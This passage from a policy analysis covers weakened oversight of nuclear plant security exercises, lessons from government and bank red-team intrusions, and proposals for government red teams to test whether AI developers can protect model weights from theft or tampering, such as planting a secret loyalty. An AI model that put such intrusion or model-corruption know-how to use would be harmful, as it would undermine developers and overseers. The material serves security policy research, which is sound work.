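It also leaves open who will choose the targets after 2028. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said the agency would still choose them. If Groom is right, the NRC will keep its most valuable power. Lyman assumes the opposite and expects the agency to observe passively. The staff may settle the matter without a public decision. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis,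 explains that the staff will now usually just inform the commissioners of changes to reactor oversight that once needed their approval, sometimes in unpublished notes. A majority of the commissioners can still call for a vote.

King told the commissioners that if they approved a change, his staff would also consider extending it, where appropriate, to the two facilities that must guard against the theft of nuclear material.

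### Maturity, realism and savings

The main argument for the change is that plants no longer need so much supervision. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, called them "among the most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities in the country", according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*. Failures have fallen since the 1990s, which supports the claim that security has improved. But nearly all of that evidence comes from exercises that the NRC led, so it shows that plants do well when an outsider chooses the attack, not whether they would stay as good without one. According to the staff's background material, exercises also still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily find in a plant's documents. For example, NRC inspectors have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets so that they do not shoot each other.

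Groom also argued that licensees know their plants best and will make the scenarios more realistic. This is plausible for details such as how long a particular door would resist a charge. But licensees will also have to pay to fix their plants' weak points. Neither Groom nor King gave evidence that scenarios written by licensees are harder or more revealing.

King also cited NRC precedents. Licensees already write the scenarios for emergency exercises, in which a plant rehearses its response to an accident, and they are expected to identify their own mistakes. The comparison is reasonable for scenario-writing, which is what King used it for. It gives less support to observation alone, because an attacker, unlike an accident, can target the weakest part of the plant. Leaving an unlikely accident out of an exercise may do little harm, but an attacker may choose a route because the guards have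 never practised defending it.

The savings are the easiest claim to check. In a fact sheet, the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the agency puts the cost of the new security inspections at about half the resources that it previously needed. The figure comes from estimates in King's paper for his own proposal, with two NRC-led exercises. They are in inspector hours per plant per year:

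| | Old programme, usual effort | Old programme, minimum effort | King's proposal, minimum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock attacks and the observed exercise | 161 | 115 | 48–69 |
| All other security inspections | 126 | 101 | 101 |
| Total | 287 | 216 | 149–170 |

The cut of 41 to 48 per cent is measured from the usual effort under the old programme to the minimum under the new one. Comparing the two minimums gives a cut of 21 to 31 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the NRC had already told its inspectors in 2025 to aim for the minimum number of checks. In that second comparison, the entire saving comes from mock attacks, since the other inspections change in content but take the same total time.

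Most of this saving would have come from simpler planning rather than fewer exercises. King estimated that two NRC-led exercises would take 144 to 208 hours in each three-year cycle, compared with the 393 hours inspectors had usually spent under the old procedure. Dropping one of the two would save only about 32 hours. With 18 inspections a year, as in 2025, that is 576 hours, or about 14 weeks of one inspector's time. The commissioners also kept the separate observation that King wanted to drop, which uses up some or all of that saving.

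The NRC's own costs are a weak reason for it to stop leading exercises. The licensee's costs for people and preparation are probably larger, and a licensee that runs the exercise itself will still have them. It will also have to find attackers and laser equipment. It will save money mainly if its exercise is simpler than the NRC's, or if an annual exercise it already has to hold can count as the test.

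### Conflict of interest and the law

Critics object to operator-run tests because the plant has an interest in the result. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and argued that they would violate the NRC's mandate from Congress.

The comparison with wrestling is a prediction, and Lyman cites no rigged exercise among those the NRC has observed since 2014. There is better evidence that companies will tilt a test in their own favor when they can. Plants added guards for the tests of the 1990s, and guards at Y-12 knew in advance what attack to expect. A government agency was in charge in both cases, so they show that licensees need watching, but not how much worse the exercises would be if licensees ran them.

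The NRC could find out by comparing the exercises it led with the licensees' exercises that its inspectors have watched at the same plants for more than a decade. If guards lost much less often in the licensees' exercises, or if those exercises revealed fewer weaknesses, the critics would have strong support. Similar results would favour the industry. King's paper contains no such comparison. The commissioners want the transition plan to draw on experience with both kinds of exercise, so the staff could still make the comparison before June 2028, although it will be harder now that the NRC has stopped recording who won.

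The NRC told Gardner, a Reuters reporter, that changing the exercises from pass-or-fail tests to training would leave critics' concerns about the conflict of interest "significantly reduced". This is partly right, because a licensee has less reason to cheat if nothing depends on the result. But weaknesses still cost money to repair, so a licensee can still gain by choosing an attack that will not reveal any. An exercise that serves mainly as training may also fail to meet Section 170D, which calls for an assessment of whether the guards can defeat the design basis threat.

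Under section 170D, the NRC "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, but the wording leaves unclear whether the NRC must run the exercises itself. The agency could argue that it has to conduct only the evaluation, and that an exercise run by someone else can form part of it. Critics could reply that conducting the evaluation includes conducting its exercises. The history favours the critics, because Congress passed this requirement a few years after the NRC had tried out the kind of programme it now plans to adopt.

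The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest is a harder obstacle, because the NRC uses none of its three safeguards when it only observes. This is tolerable until 2028 because each plant also faces an NRC-led exercise. After that, the law will still require the agency to mitigate conflicts but let it choose how, so it will need other safeguards or will have to explain why it needs none.

At least one commissioner, Matthew Marzano, saw a conflict of interest in exercises led by licensees. The NRC's *VR-SECY-26-0015* (2026), which records the commissioners' votes, came out the day after the memorandum. Markey, now a senator, raised Marzano's vote at a budget hearing on 13 May (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). According to Markey, Marzano had written that the new procedures might violate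 the Atomic Energy Act. Marzano confirmed that he saw a conflict of interest. He thought licensees might be able to run the exercises if the NRC could manage the conflict, but that this needed more legal analysis. The commissioners had therefore chosen the goal of licensee-led exercises before settling whether the law allowed them.

Markey compared the plan to letting students write and grade their own exam. He also described the 2005 law as requiring inspections "free of any conflict of interest", but Congress enacted only a duty to mitigate such conflicts. If Congress had adopted the stronger wording, or had required the NRC to choose the targets and supply the attackers, the agency would have had much less freedom to withdraw.

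### How a testing programme wears away

Since 2014 the programme has shrunk in steps that each seemed modest. That year the NRC added the observation of a licensee's exercise to make up for a cut. From 2029 that observation will be the whole programme.

Each cut also made the next one easier to defend. Some in the industry called King's two exercises an increase in oversight, although plants had faced two until December 2025.

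Good results also weaken a programme. When many plants failed, the tests were obviously finding problems. Now that few fail, each exercise looks like an expensive way to confirm that plants are well guarded, which everyone already believes. The low failure rate could mean that the tests are no longer needed or that they are keeping the guards prepared, and nobody can be sure which without cutting back the tests and accepting some risk.

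The costs and benefits also fall on different people. Every exercise takes money and staff time from the licensee, which has a trade association that can write three letters in six months. People who live near a plant benefit from a good test, but they never learn about the attack it deterred, and the details of any weakness are secret. Politicians hear more from licensees than from these residents. At the May hearing, the committee's chairman, Shelley Moore Capito, welcomed lower "regulatory costs paid by industry", and Nieh reported savings of about $9 million and 40 full-time posts across the NRC's oversight programme. The proposed budget would also cut funding for the agency's inspector general, whose office had investigated the exercises, by about a quarter.

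Who pays is only part of the explanation. The attacks of 2001 changed the politics, and in 2004 the NRC made the exercises harder and more frequent, even though plant owners bore much of the cost then too. An industry that bears the cost will keep pressing for less testing, and it is likely to succeed when public attention fades or a government that shares its view takes office. Some of the reductions may be sensible, which makes the harmful ones harder to recognise.

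A government setting up tests of AI developers could prepare for this pressure by writing into law which powers the regulator must keep, starting with the choice of target. It could also charge each developer a fixed annual fee regardless of the number of tests, so that lobbying for fewer tests would save less money. Developers would still have reasons to object, because tests are disruptive and losing is embarrassing. Publishing the number of failures would help outsiders notice if the tests became easier.

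## What red teams have found in government and financial systems

Force-on-force exercises test whether armed guards can keep intruders away from equipment such as a pump, but someone who wants to copy model weights would more likely break in over a computer network. The closest evidence on how such a theft might go comes from government red teams and from regulator-supervised mock attacks on banks. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call for the government teams to test AI companies' infrastructure as well. In most of the published government cases, the attackers got much of what they were after, and the defenders often took weeks or months to notice them, if they noticed at all.

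### Eligible Receiver and the weapon tests

In June 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, attacked military networks without warning the people who ran them. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), the team had about 25 members and could use only equipment and software that anyone could obtain, not the NSA's secret tools. Within four days it had broken into networks across the Defense Department, including the command centre that would pass on the president's orders in a war. Most of the officers responsible for the machines did not know about the break-ins. The exercise also showed that nobody was in charge of defending the department's networks as a whole, and at the end of 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force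 to do it.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews tests that Pentagon teams carried out from 2012 to 2017 on weapon systems under development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team copied 100 gigabytes of data.

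The defenders did badly too. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went unnoticed even though it made its activity as obvious as it could. In one test the intrusion alarm detected the attackers, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. In another, the attackers forced a system to restart, and the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed on its own.

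These teams worked under tighter limits than a real enemy would. Most had between a few days and a few weeks, one had only 41 hours, and they mostly used simple tools. One team could not touch the contractor's own network, although the weapon depended on it, and another could not attack through classified networks. A Pentagon test official told the GAO that the speed of a break-in was therefore a poor measure of security, since an enemy with months to work does not care whether a password takes an hour or three days to crack. That is a good reason to give less weight to reports of fast break-ins. But the teams nearly always found a serious weakness even with so little time, and a patient attacker would probably have found more.

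Some programme managers objected that the tests were unfair because the testers received information about the system's design that an enemy would not have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the information made up for the testers' limited time and money. This reply is sound if the test is meant to imitate a foreign state, which could get the same information by spying, but it would be less convincing if the test were meant to imitate amateurs.

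Other managers were confident in their systems' security although the systems had never been tested. When the GAO asked officials at one agency why they were confident, they listed the security controls they had installed.

### Five months inside a federal agency

The most detailed public account of a long test comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. The law lets CISA look for weaknesses in other agencies' systems with or without telling them first. In early 2023 it used this power to test a large agency that it has not named. A few trusted contacts at the agency knew about the test, but its network defenders did not.

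The red team imitated hackers working for a foreign state. It aimed to take over the agency's network and find ways into other networks from there. It left the system logs intact, which real hackers might not have done, so that the defenders could later reconstruct what had happened.

The team first got into a group of servers through a flaw that the agency had left unrepaired for three months. It told its contacts at once, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. The team eventually controlled the whole group. It could not get from there into the agency's main office network because it had no passwords that worked on both, so it got in separately by deceiving an employee. Inside, it found a file of passwords left by a former employee. The agency had not changed two of the most useful ones in over eight years.

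The team used these to take control of the entire office network and reach the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. It then went through the agency's connections with other parts of government to get into a computer at another agency. CISA points out that ordinary tests and audits rarely cover such routes, partly because the network on the other side belongs to someone else.

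The team worked for five months before CISA told the agency's security operations centre, the group that watches for intrusions, about the exercise. By then the team had met its main objectives and had begun using cruder tools to see whether anyone would react. A fault in one of its tools had sent 8 gigabytes of data across the network in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. A terabyte would take 125 afternoons at that rate, so an attacker might be able to take even a large model out of a badly monitored network within a year.

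CISA describes the team as undetected throughout this period, though there had been signs of its activity. Security software had caught some of the team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on their servers without telling the security operations centre, and the team could see them searching and moved elsewhere. The agency's forensic staff wrote a report on the first break-in, but they covered only the servers where the attack had started and missed how far the team had gone. If the test had counted any alarm as a detection, the agency's security would have looked much better than it was.

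Like the nuclear guards who counted their attackers, the defenders had adapted to their usual tests rather than to real threats. They were used to catching the agency's own red teams, which worked in familiar ways. CISA's team worked differently and got past nearly all of the defenders' detection rules.

For the next three months the red team worked with the defenders. It did not tell them which machines it had entered, so that they would learn to find intruders themselves, and they became measurably faster. The agency removed as unnecessary over 30 per cent of its service accounts, which programs use to log in to one another, and has since changed over 85 per cent of its service account passwords. It also rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch and began checking for servers sending unusual data to the internet.

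### Companies that asked for a test

CISA tests private companies only when they ask. In February 2023 it published the results of a 2022 test on a large critical infrastructure organisation with several sites, whose security CISA considered mature. The team moved between sites and came close to two of the organisation's most sensitive business systems. A second login check kept it out of one, and it ran out of time before it could finish attacking the other. The organisation noticed none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response, but it would have passed a test scored only on whether the team reached its final goal.

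A later test of another organisation lasted about three months and went worse. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, reports that the red team got in through a hidden entrance that a different company had left after an earlier security test. The team took over a server that controls who may log in across the network and, according to CISA's announcement (CISA, 2024), reached a screen from which staff operate industrial equipment. This time the defenders saw early signs of the attack but did not act on them quickly. The organisation's leaders had also given low priority to a weakness that their own security staff had reported.

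These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Both organisations volunteered, and CISA presumably publishes the tests that have the most to teach, so it is probably less likely to write about a company that kept the red team out.

### Are the Pentagon's networks getting harder to enter?

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assesses military networks every year, so its findings come closer to showing a trend. According to *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019), the office said in its annual report for 2018 that red teams were finding the networks harder to breach, but it estimated that the defences were not improving faster than potential enemies were.

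The latest report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), again finds that red teams have more trouble getting in and staying in, but it also warns that the teams need more resources. Attackers who are short of people and tools will get in less often whether or not the defences have improved. The shortage dates back to at least 2022, when DOT&E carried out 49 assessments and its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* summary reported that persistent shortfalls limited how well red teams could imitate a foreign state. The defences have probably improved somewhat, given how weak they were at the start, but the public reports do not give the number of successful attacks or how long teams stayed hidden, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change is due to better defences.

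The number of assessments had risen to more than 70 by 2025, but they were of very different kinds. Only 16 measured the effect of attacks on military exercises. Another 12 were cooperative events, in which attackers and defenders mostly worked together. In nine physical assessments, teams tried to get into secure buildings, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder attack the computers inside. Anyone who protects model weights faces the same risk, because even a good firewall does little to stop an intruder with physical access to the server.

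Six were long campaigns in which red teams kept their access to networks. The teams used footholds at military commands in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another, as a foreign state would. These campaigns are probably the most realistic tests the Pentagon has. They also save effort, since a team that is already inside can support several exercises at once. In 2023 DOT&E had, in some places, merged these long-term teams, the exercise teams and intelligence specialists into a single opposing force.

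Exercises still restrict the attackers. Military commands worried that attacks might spoil the training, so they allowed only controlled, low-impact effects. Crews on Navy ships reported more of the red teams' intrusions than before, which DOT&E credits to an embedded team of defenders and to prepared responses that those defenders sent out before each assessment. Some of the improvement may depend on this reminder, which crews would not get before an intrusion by a foreign intelligence service.

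### Weaknesses that stayed open

A test does little good if nobody fixes the weaknesses it finds. In one of the weapon tests the GAO reviewed, the developers had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. The programme's officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, and they blamed the contractor.

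The Pentagon's Inspector General found that this was a general problem, reporting in 2012 that military organisations were not properly correcting the weaknesses red teams found. DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that the organisations had fixed some weaknesses, partly fixed others and left others unfixed, often without adding them to a formal list of repairs. The public summary withholds the totals. One command, responsible for operations in Latin America, sent evidence that it was dealing with 19 of the 41 weaknesses that concerned it.

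The auditors found several causes. Some organisations never worked out how a weakness could affect their missions, some did not set money aside, and some red team reports never reached the people who could act on them. Above all, nobody in the department was responsible for making sure that repairs happened. The department's ten accredited red teams also had no common plan for staff, training or tools, and could not meet all requests. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations directed at the Secretary of Defense, but DoD OIG lists four of the audit's recommendations as still open, including one for the same Latin America command to deal with its remaining weaknesses.

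The NRC has handled repairs better, since its inspectors used to stay until a plant had at least a temporary fix. A military network is harder to repair than a gap in a fence because changing one program can break another, and officials from one programme told GAO that fully testing a software fix could take months. This explains some delay, but not why an organisation would leave a weakness off its list of repairs.

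### The cuts of 2025

Both main US testing programmes lost people in 2025. In March a penetration tester who had worked for CISA wrote that the government had ended a contract for one of its red teams, affecting more than 100 people, and that a second team had gone soon afterwards. CISA replied that it had cancelled some contracts to avoid duplication but had not laid off its red team, which was still operating. The two accounts are compatible if the people who left were contractors. In October, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) made restoring CISA's staff and funding one of its five main recommendations to the administration and Congress.

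In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that month and later removed 90 of them, according to the GAO findings reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It had good reasons for removing some, such as programmes that had been cancelled or merged, but it removed others simply because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The GAO also found that the remaining staff lacked expertise in some areas, such as electronic warfare.

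Hegseth gave the order when the 2025 fiscal year was two-thirds over, so that year's 70-odd cyber assessments do not show that the office coped well with the cuts. The report on 2026 will be better evidence.

### Supervised attacks on banks

Financial regulators can test more organisations by having banks hire private red teams to attack their live systems while the regulator oversees the test. The Bank of England began its programme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that each country could choose to adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by national authorities to undergo such tests, normally every three years, and the central banks have revised TIBER-EU to match it.

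The three schemes follow much the same steps. Under DORA and the detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025, a test goes roughly like this:

1. The authority tells the bank that it must hold a test. The bank appoints a control team, a small group of employees who manage the test and keep it secret from everyone else. The control team proposes which critical functions to test, such as payments, and the authority approves the choice.
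2. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack this particular bank and how. The control team picks at least three scenarios from its work.
3. The red team plans its attack, and the authority has to approve the plan. The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks.
4. The control team tells the defenders what has happened. They write their own account of what they saw, and then both sides go through the attack together.
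5. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority certifies that the test met the rules.

During the attack, the control team may give the testers a "leg-up", such as a working login, if they get stuck. This saves time and lets the testers examine the inner defences. Nuclear exercises lost that chance whenever guards stopped the attackers at the fence. The control team can also halt the test if it is about to do real damage. If the defenders discover the attack early, the two sides can in some cases continue openly, and that time still counts towards the 12 weeks.

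The EU requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and at least two more testers with two years each. The company providing the team must supply at least five references from similar work and carry insurance against its own misconduct and negligence. CBEST relies instead on a scheme run by the industry body CREST, which accredits companies and their senior testers.

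A bank that chooses and pays its attackers has a conflict of interest. A testing company that wants to be hired again might avoid embarrassing its client, although it also has to protect its reputation for finding weaknesses. The EU deals with this partly through rules on who may attack. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must bring in outsiders for at least every third test, and the intelligence firm must always be external. The authority also controls the scope of the test and the plan of attack, whereas the NRC may give up that control after 2028.

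The British and European schemes have no pass mark. The EU certificate confirms that the bank carried out the test properly, and a bank can receive one even if the red team reached every target. The authority then follows up on the repairs through its normal supervision. The NRC's new approach similarly treats a lost exercise as a lesson, and the banks' experience suggests this can work when the regulator still controls the test.

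The Bank of England publishes a summary of common problems, such as weak control over who can log in to what and poor monitoring, but not how often the attackers succeeded. Customers cannot find out how their own bank did, and researchers cannot check whether banks are improving. Publishing the details would help criminals, but a yearly count like the NRC's would help them much less.

### Why attackers seem to win more often than at nuclear plants

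Guards at nuclear plants lost about 3 per cent of NRC-led exercises between 2018 and 2025. In the three CISA tests, the attackers took over the network twice and came close to sensitive systems the third time. The tests were so different, however, that these figures say little about whether plants are better protected than computers:

| | NRC-led nuclear exercise | CISA's test of the federal agency | Bank test under DORA |
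|---|---|---|---|
| What the defenders know | When it will happen, but not the plan | Nothing | Nothing |
| Length of the attack | Less than a day | Five months | At least 12 weeks |
| Attackers' tools | Lasers and simulated explosives | Real intrusion software | Real intrusion software |
| Who attacks | Industry team under NRC supervision | Government team | Usually a private company that the bank hires |
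| Goal | Destroy a complete target set | Take over the network and find ways into others | Reach the targets in each scenario |

A red team with more time is much more likely to get in. If it has a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a way in, and failed attempts alert no one, its chance of success over five months (about 150 days) is 78 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). An armed attacker at a nuclear site with the same 1 per cent chance gets only one attempt, because the gunfire alerts everyone. Computer defenders can lower a red team's odds by noticing failed attempts, so their poor record of detection matters more than any single weakness.

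Surprise matters too. If mock attackers could come without notice on an ordinary night, nuclear guards would surely lose more often.

The goals also differ in difficulty. Mock attackers at a nuclear plant win only by destroying a complete target set, whereas a red team often gets credit for taking control of a network, an earlier stage that is closer to getting inside the plant's fence than to causing a meltdown. But a red team's results are more certain because it actually logs in to the server, while a nuclear exercise needs a controller to decide whether a simulated explosion would have opened a door.

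The choice of cases also exaggerates the gap. The nuclear figure covers every exercise that the NRC led, while CISA chose to write about only a handful of its tests. The weapons that the GAO reviewed were still in development, when a developer would expect to find faults, whereas nuclear plants have had decades to prepare for a known kind of attacker.

The red team results are strong evidence that a skilled team can get into a large organisation's network and stay there. They are weaker evidence that the team could then remove terabytes of model weights without being stopped. The 100 gigabytes that one team copied from a weapon system is much less than a leading model's weights, and none of the CISA teams set out to steal a single very large file.

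## Government tests of AI developers' security: what exists and what is proposed

The AI testing programmes that the US government has announced cover what a model can do. Most plans for the government to test whether someone could steal a model are still proposals.

### What the US government tests now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models under agreements with their developers. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the model's full capabilities.

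Testing a model's cybersecurity capabilities is different from testing how well the model is protected from theft. In a capability test, an evaluator might give the model a server program and measure how well it finds flaws in the code. In a test of protection, a red team would look for flaws in the developer's servers and try to steal the weights. Capability results can help decide which models most need protection, since a thief would gain more from a model that is good at hacking, but they provide no evidence that the protection works. In its announcement, NIST also promises research on AI security, which might include weight protection, but it describes no test attacks on a developer's systems.

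The White House's new framework for reviewing advanced models also appears to concern capabilities. President Trump ordered it in an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order's aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But the review covers how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

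The order does require safeguards against hacking, insiders and disclosure for models that developers submit for review. These should make it harder to steal a model through the review, but they do little to protect the weights on the developer's own computers.

The White House has not published the framework, and the benchmark for deciding which models it covers is classified. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for a public version and for details such as who would make the decisions and how developers could appeal. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that Congress needs to see the framework to write its own rules. The classified text could include a test of how well developers protect model weights, but the public descriptions do not suggest one.

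The government may also have tested an AI developer's defences without announcing it. CISA tests companies on request and did not name the ones it wrote about. The NSA offers free penetration tests to defence contractors, according to the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). An AI developer with a defence contract might qualify. Outsiders would probably learn of such a test only if the agency or the developer published it.

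### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

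The accord set no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
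| End of December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans and when they will be ready |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

No item on this list specifically concerns weight security or mock attacks. A company could count protection against theft among its technical safety controls, and its auditor could hire a red team to test it. But the company could also satisfy the wording of the list by examining only how its models behave. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

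Each company will hire its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as a bank choosing its own red team. In the EU, however, the authority must approve the scope and attack plan of the bank's test, and the published commitments include no similar requirement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is a good one. Mitch and colleagues report that some scanning tools used to check companies' security in the payment card industry missed known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

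The January standards will be internal, so each company will apparently write its own and decide at first whether it meets them. The Defense Department had discouraging results when it let contractors certify their own compliance with its computer security rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that some had not even set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment to win contracts.

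### What developers have disclosed

AI companies also test their own security, but by 2025 they had published little that outsiders could use to judge it. Mitch and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft had in-house red teams for their overall security and separate teams for their AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had red teams for their models and, in some cases, appeared to occasionally hire outsiders to test their networks. The researchers could not be more definite about the network tests even after 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few of the interviewees were current employees of AI companies.

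A company that advertises its red teaming may be referring only to attempts to make its model misbehave. A useful disclosure about weight security would describe what access the attackers started with, how long they had, whether they reached the weights, and when the defenders noticed. Companies could publish this without revealing the flaw that let the attackers in.

Companies have disclosed more about the security they plan to have. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compares some of these plans with RAND's security levels, which Nevo helped create. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework called for only Security Level 2 to protect a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. According to Nevo, version 2 of OpenAI's framework made no concrete security commitments even for models that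 would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Later versions may commit to more, but such commitments would not show that the defences work.

### A compulsory test under a new law

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in seven sets of American security rules (their table lists eight), including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. They could not tell which set had produced the best security because too little data on companies' security was public. They then sketched three possible regimes for AI. Only the strictest, SAFE-AI, includes attacks by government red teams.

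SAFE-AI would require Congress to pass a law turning CAISI into a regulator, overseen by a five-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The regulator would sort developers into tiers by how much computation they used to train a model, with the top tier starting at perhaps 10²⁶ operations. Developers in that tier would have to follow detailed rules and meet broader goals, such as preventing skilled state hackers from copying or altering a model's weights. Red teams from the NSA or CISA would then attack the model, the systems that run it and the outside products those systems depend on.

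Unlike the guards who play the attackers at nuclear plants, these attackers would have no commercial interest in the result. They would report to the regulator, which would use their findings to recommend improvements.

A developer that failed an audit or broke a rule would first receive a list of repairs, with perhaps 30 days to correct critical problems and 90 days for moderate ones. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, publish its failure or suspend its training and release of advanced models. In the report's example, the fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, with total fines capped at perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would reach its $1 billion cap after 198 days. A rich developer might decide to pay the fines, so suspension would probably be the stronger threat.

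The report leaves open whether a successful mock theft would itself be a violation. It arguably would be, since the developer would have failed to protect the weights. But the NRC's experience suggests that penalising a loss encourages arguments about the scenario. The regulator could instead penalise only developers that fail to fix the weakness afterwards. This would also help avoid the Pentagon's problem of red teams finding the same weaknesses again.

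The other two regimes rely on outside auditors and scans for known flaws. Under one, a developer could lose its authorisation to supply AI to federal agencies, and under the other, an industry body could withdraw the developer's certificate. Both would be easier to set up but would provide much less evidence about how a developer would cope with a determined intruder.

### Red teams from the intelligence agencies

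Banerjee and Aarne would start with developers that volunteer. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to get into a developer's training data, computing clusters and the systems it uses to build models. Separately, private specialists would assume that an attacker had already got in, and try to corrupt a model on equipment set aside for the test. They divide the work this way because few teams are good at both tasks, and because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars.

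One or two companies would take part at first, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could make the tests compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that it has designated as critical infrastructure. The proposal includes no penalty for doing badly. The results would be classified, though participating companies would receive anonymised lessons.

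The proposal mainly targets tampering, such as hiding a secret loyalty in a model, so it would only partly test protection against theft. A team that took over a computing cluster might be able to copy the model's weights, but altering the training data would not require access to them. The government could close this gap with little extra effort by also asking the intelligence teams to extract a file as large as the weights.

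Nevo proposes tougher attacks every three months, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's most advanced methods. The agencies' teams would break into buildings, deceive employees and use zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker. Some tests would start with an insider's login, to see whether the defences could stop a disloyal employee.

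The quarterly tests would have to be much shorter than CISA's five-month attack on a federal agency, or several teams would have to work at once. Short tests would be good at finding technical flaws but worse at showing whether a developer would notice a patient intruder. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly, but Nevo does not name a law requiring this or a penalty for refusing.

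### A standard and private audits

The SL5 Task Force, which published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is a non-profit project whose participants include AI companies, data centre operators and government representatives. It has no authority over developers, but it wants those that choose SL5 to be able to implement it within about six months. The task force judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI can automate AI research. If so, a developer tested today against the most capable states would very likely lose, although the test could still show which defence to strengthen first.

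The draft standard would give a red team specific claims to test. For example, it calls for a network with no outside connections and for isolated enclaves around the weights, with a limit on outgoing data. A red team could look for a forgotten connection or try to smuggle a file out of an enclave. But the draft's ten families of controls do not include the family that contains penetration testing in NIST's general catalogue. Later drafts may add it, because the first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security standards too.

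The draft also lets a developer's own chief security officer or site manager approve its secure facilities. That person knows the site well but works for a company that wants to open it on time. An outside red team would be a useful check on this approval.

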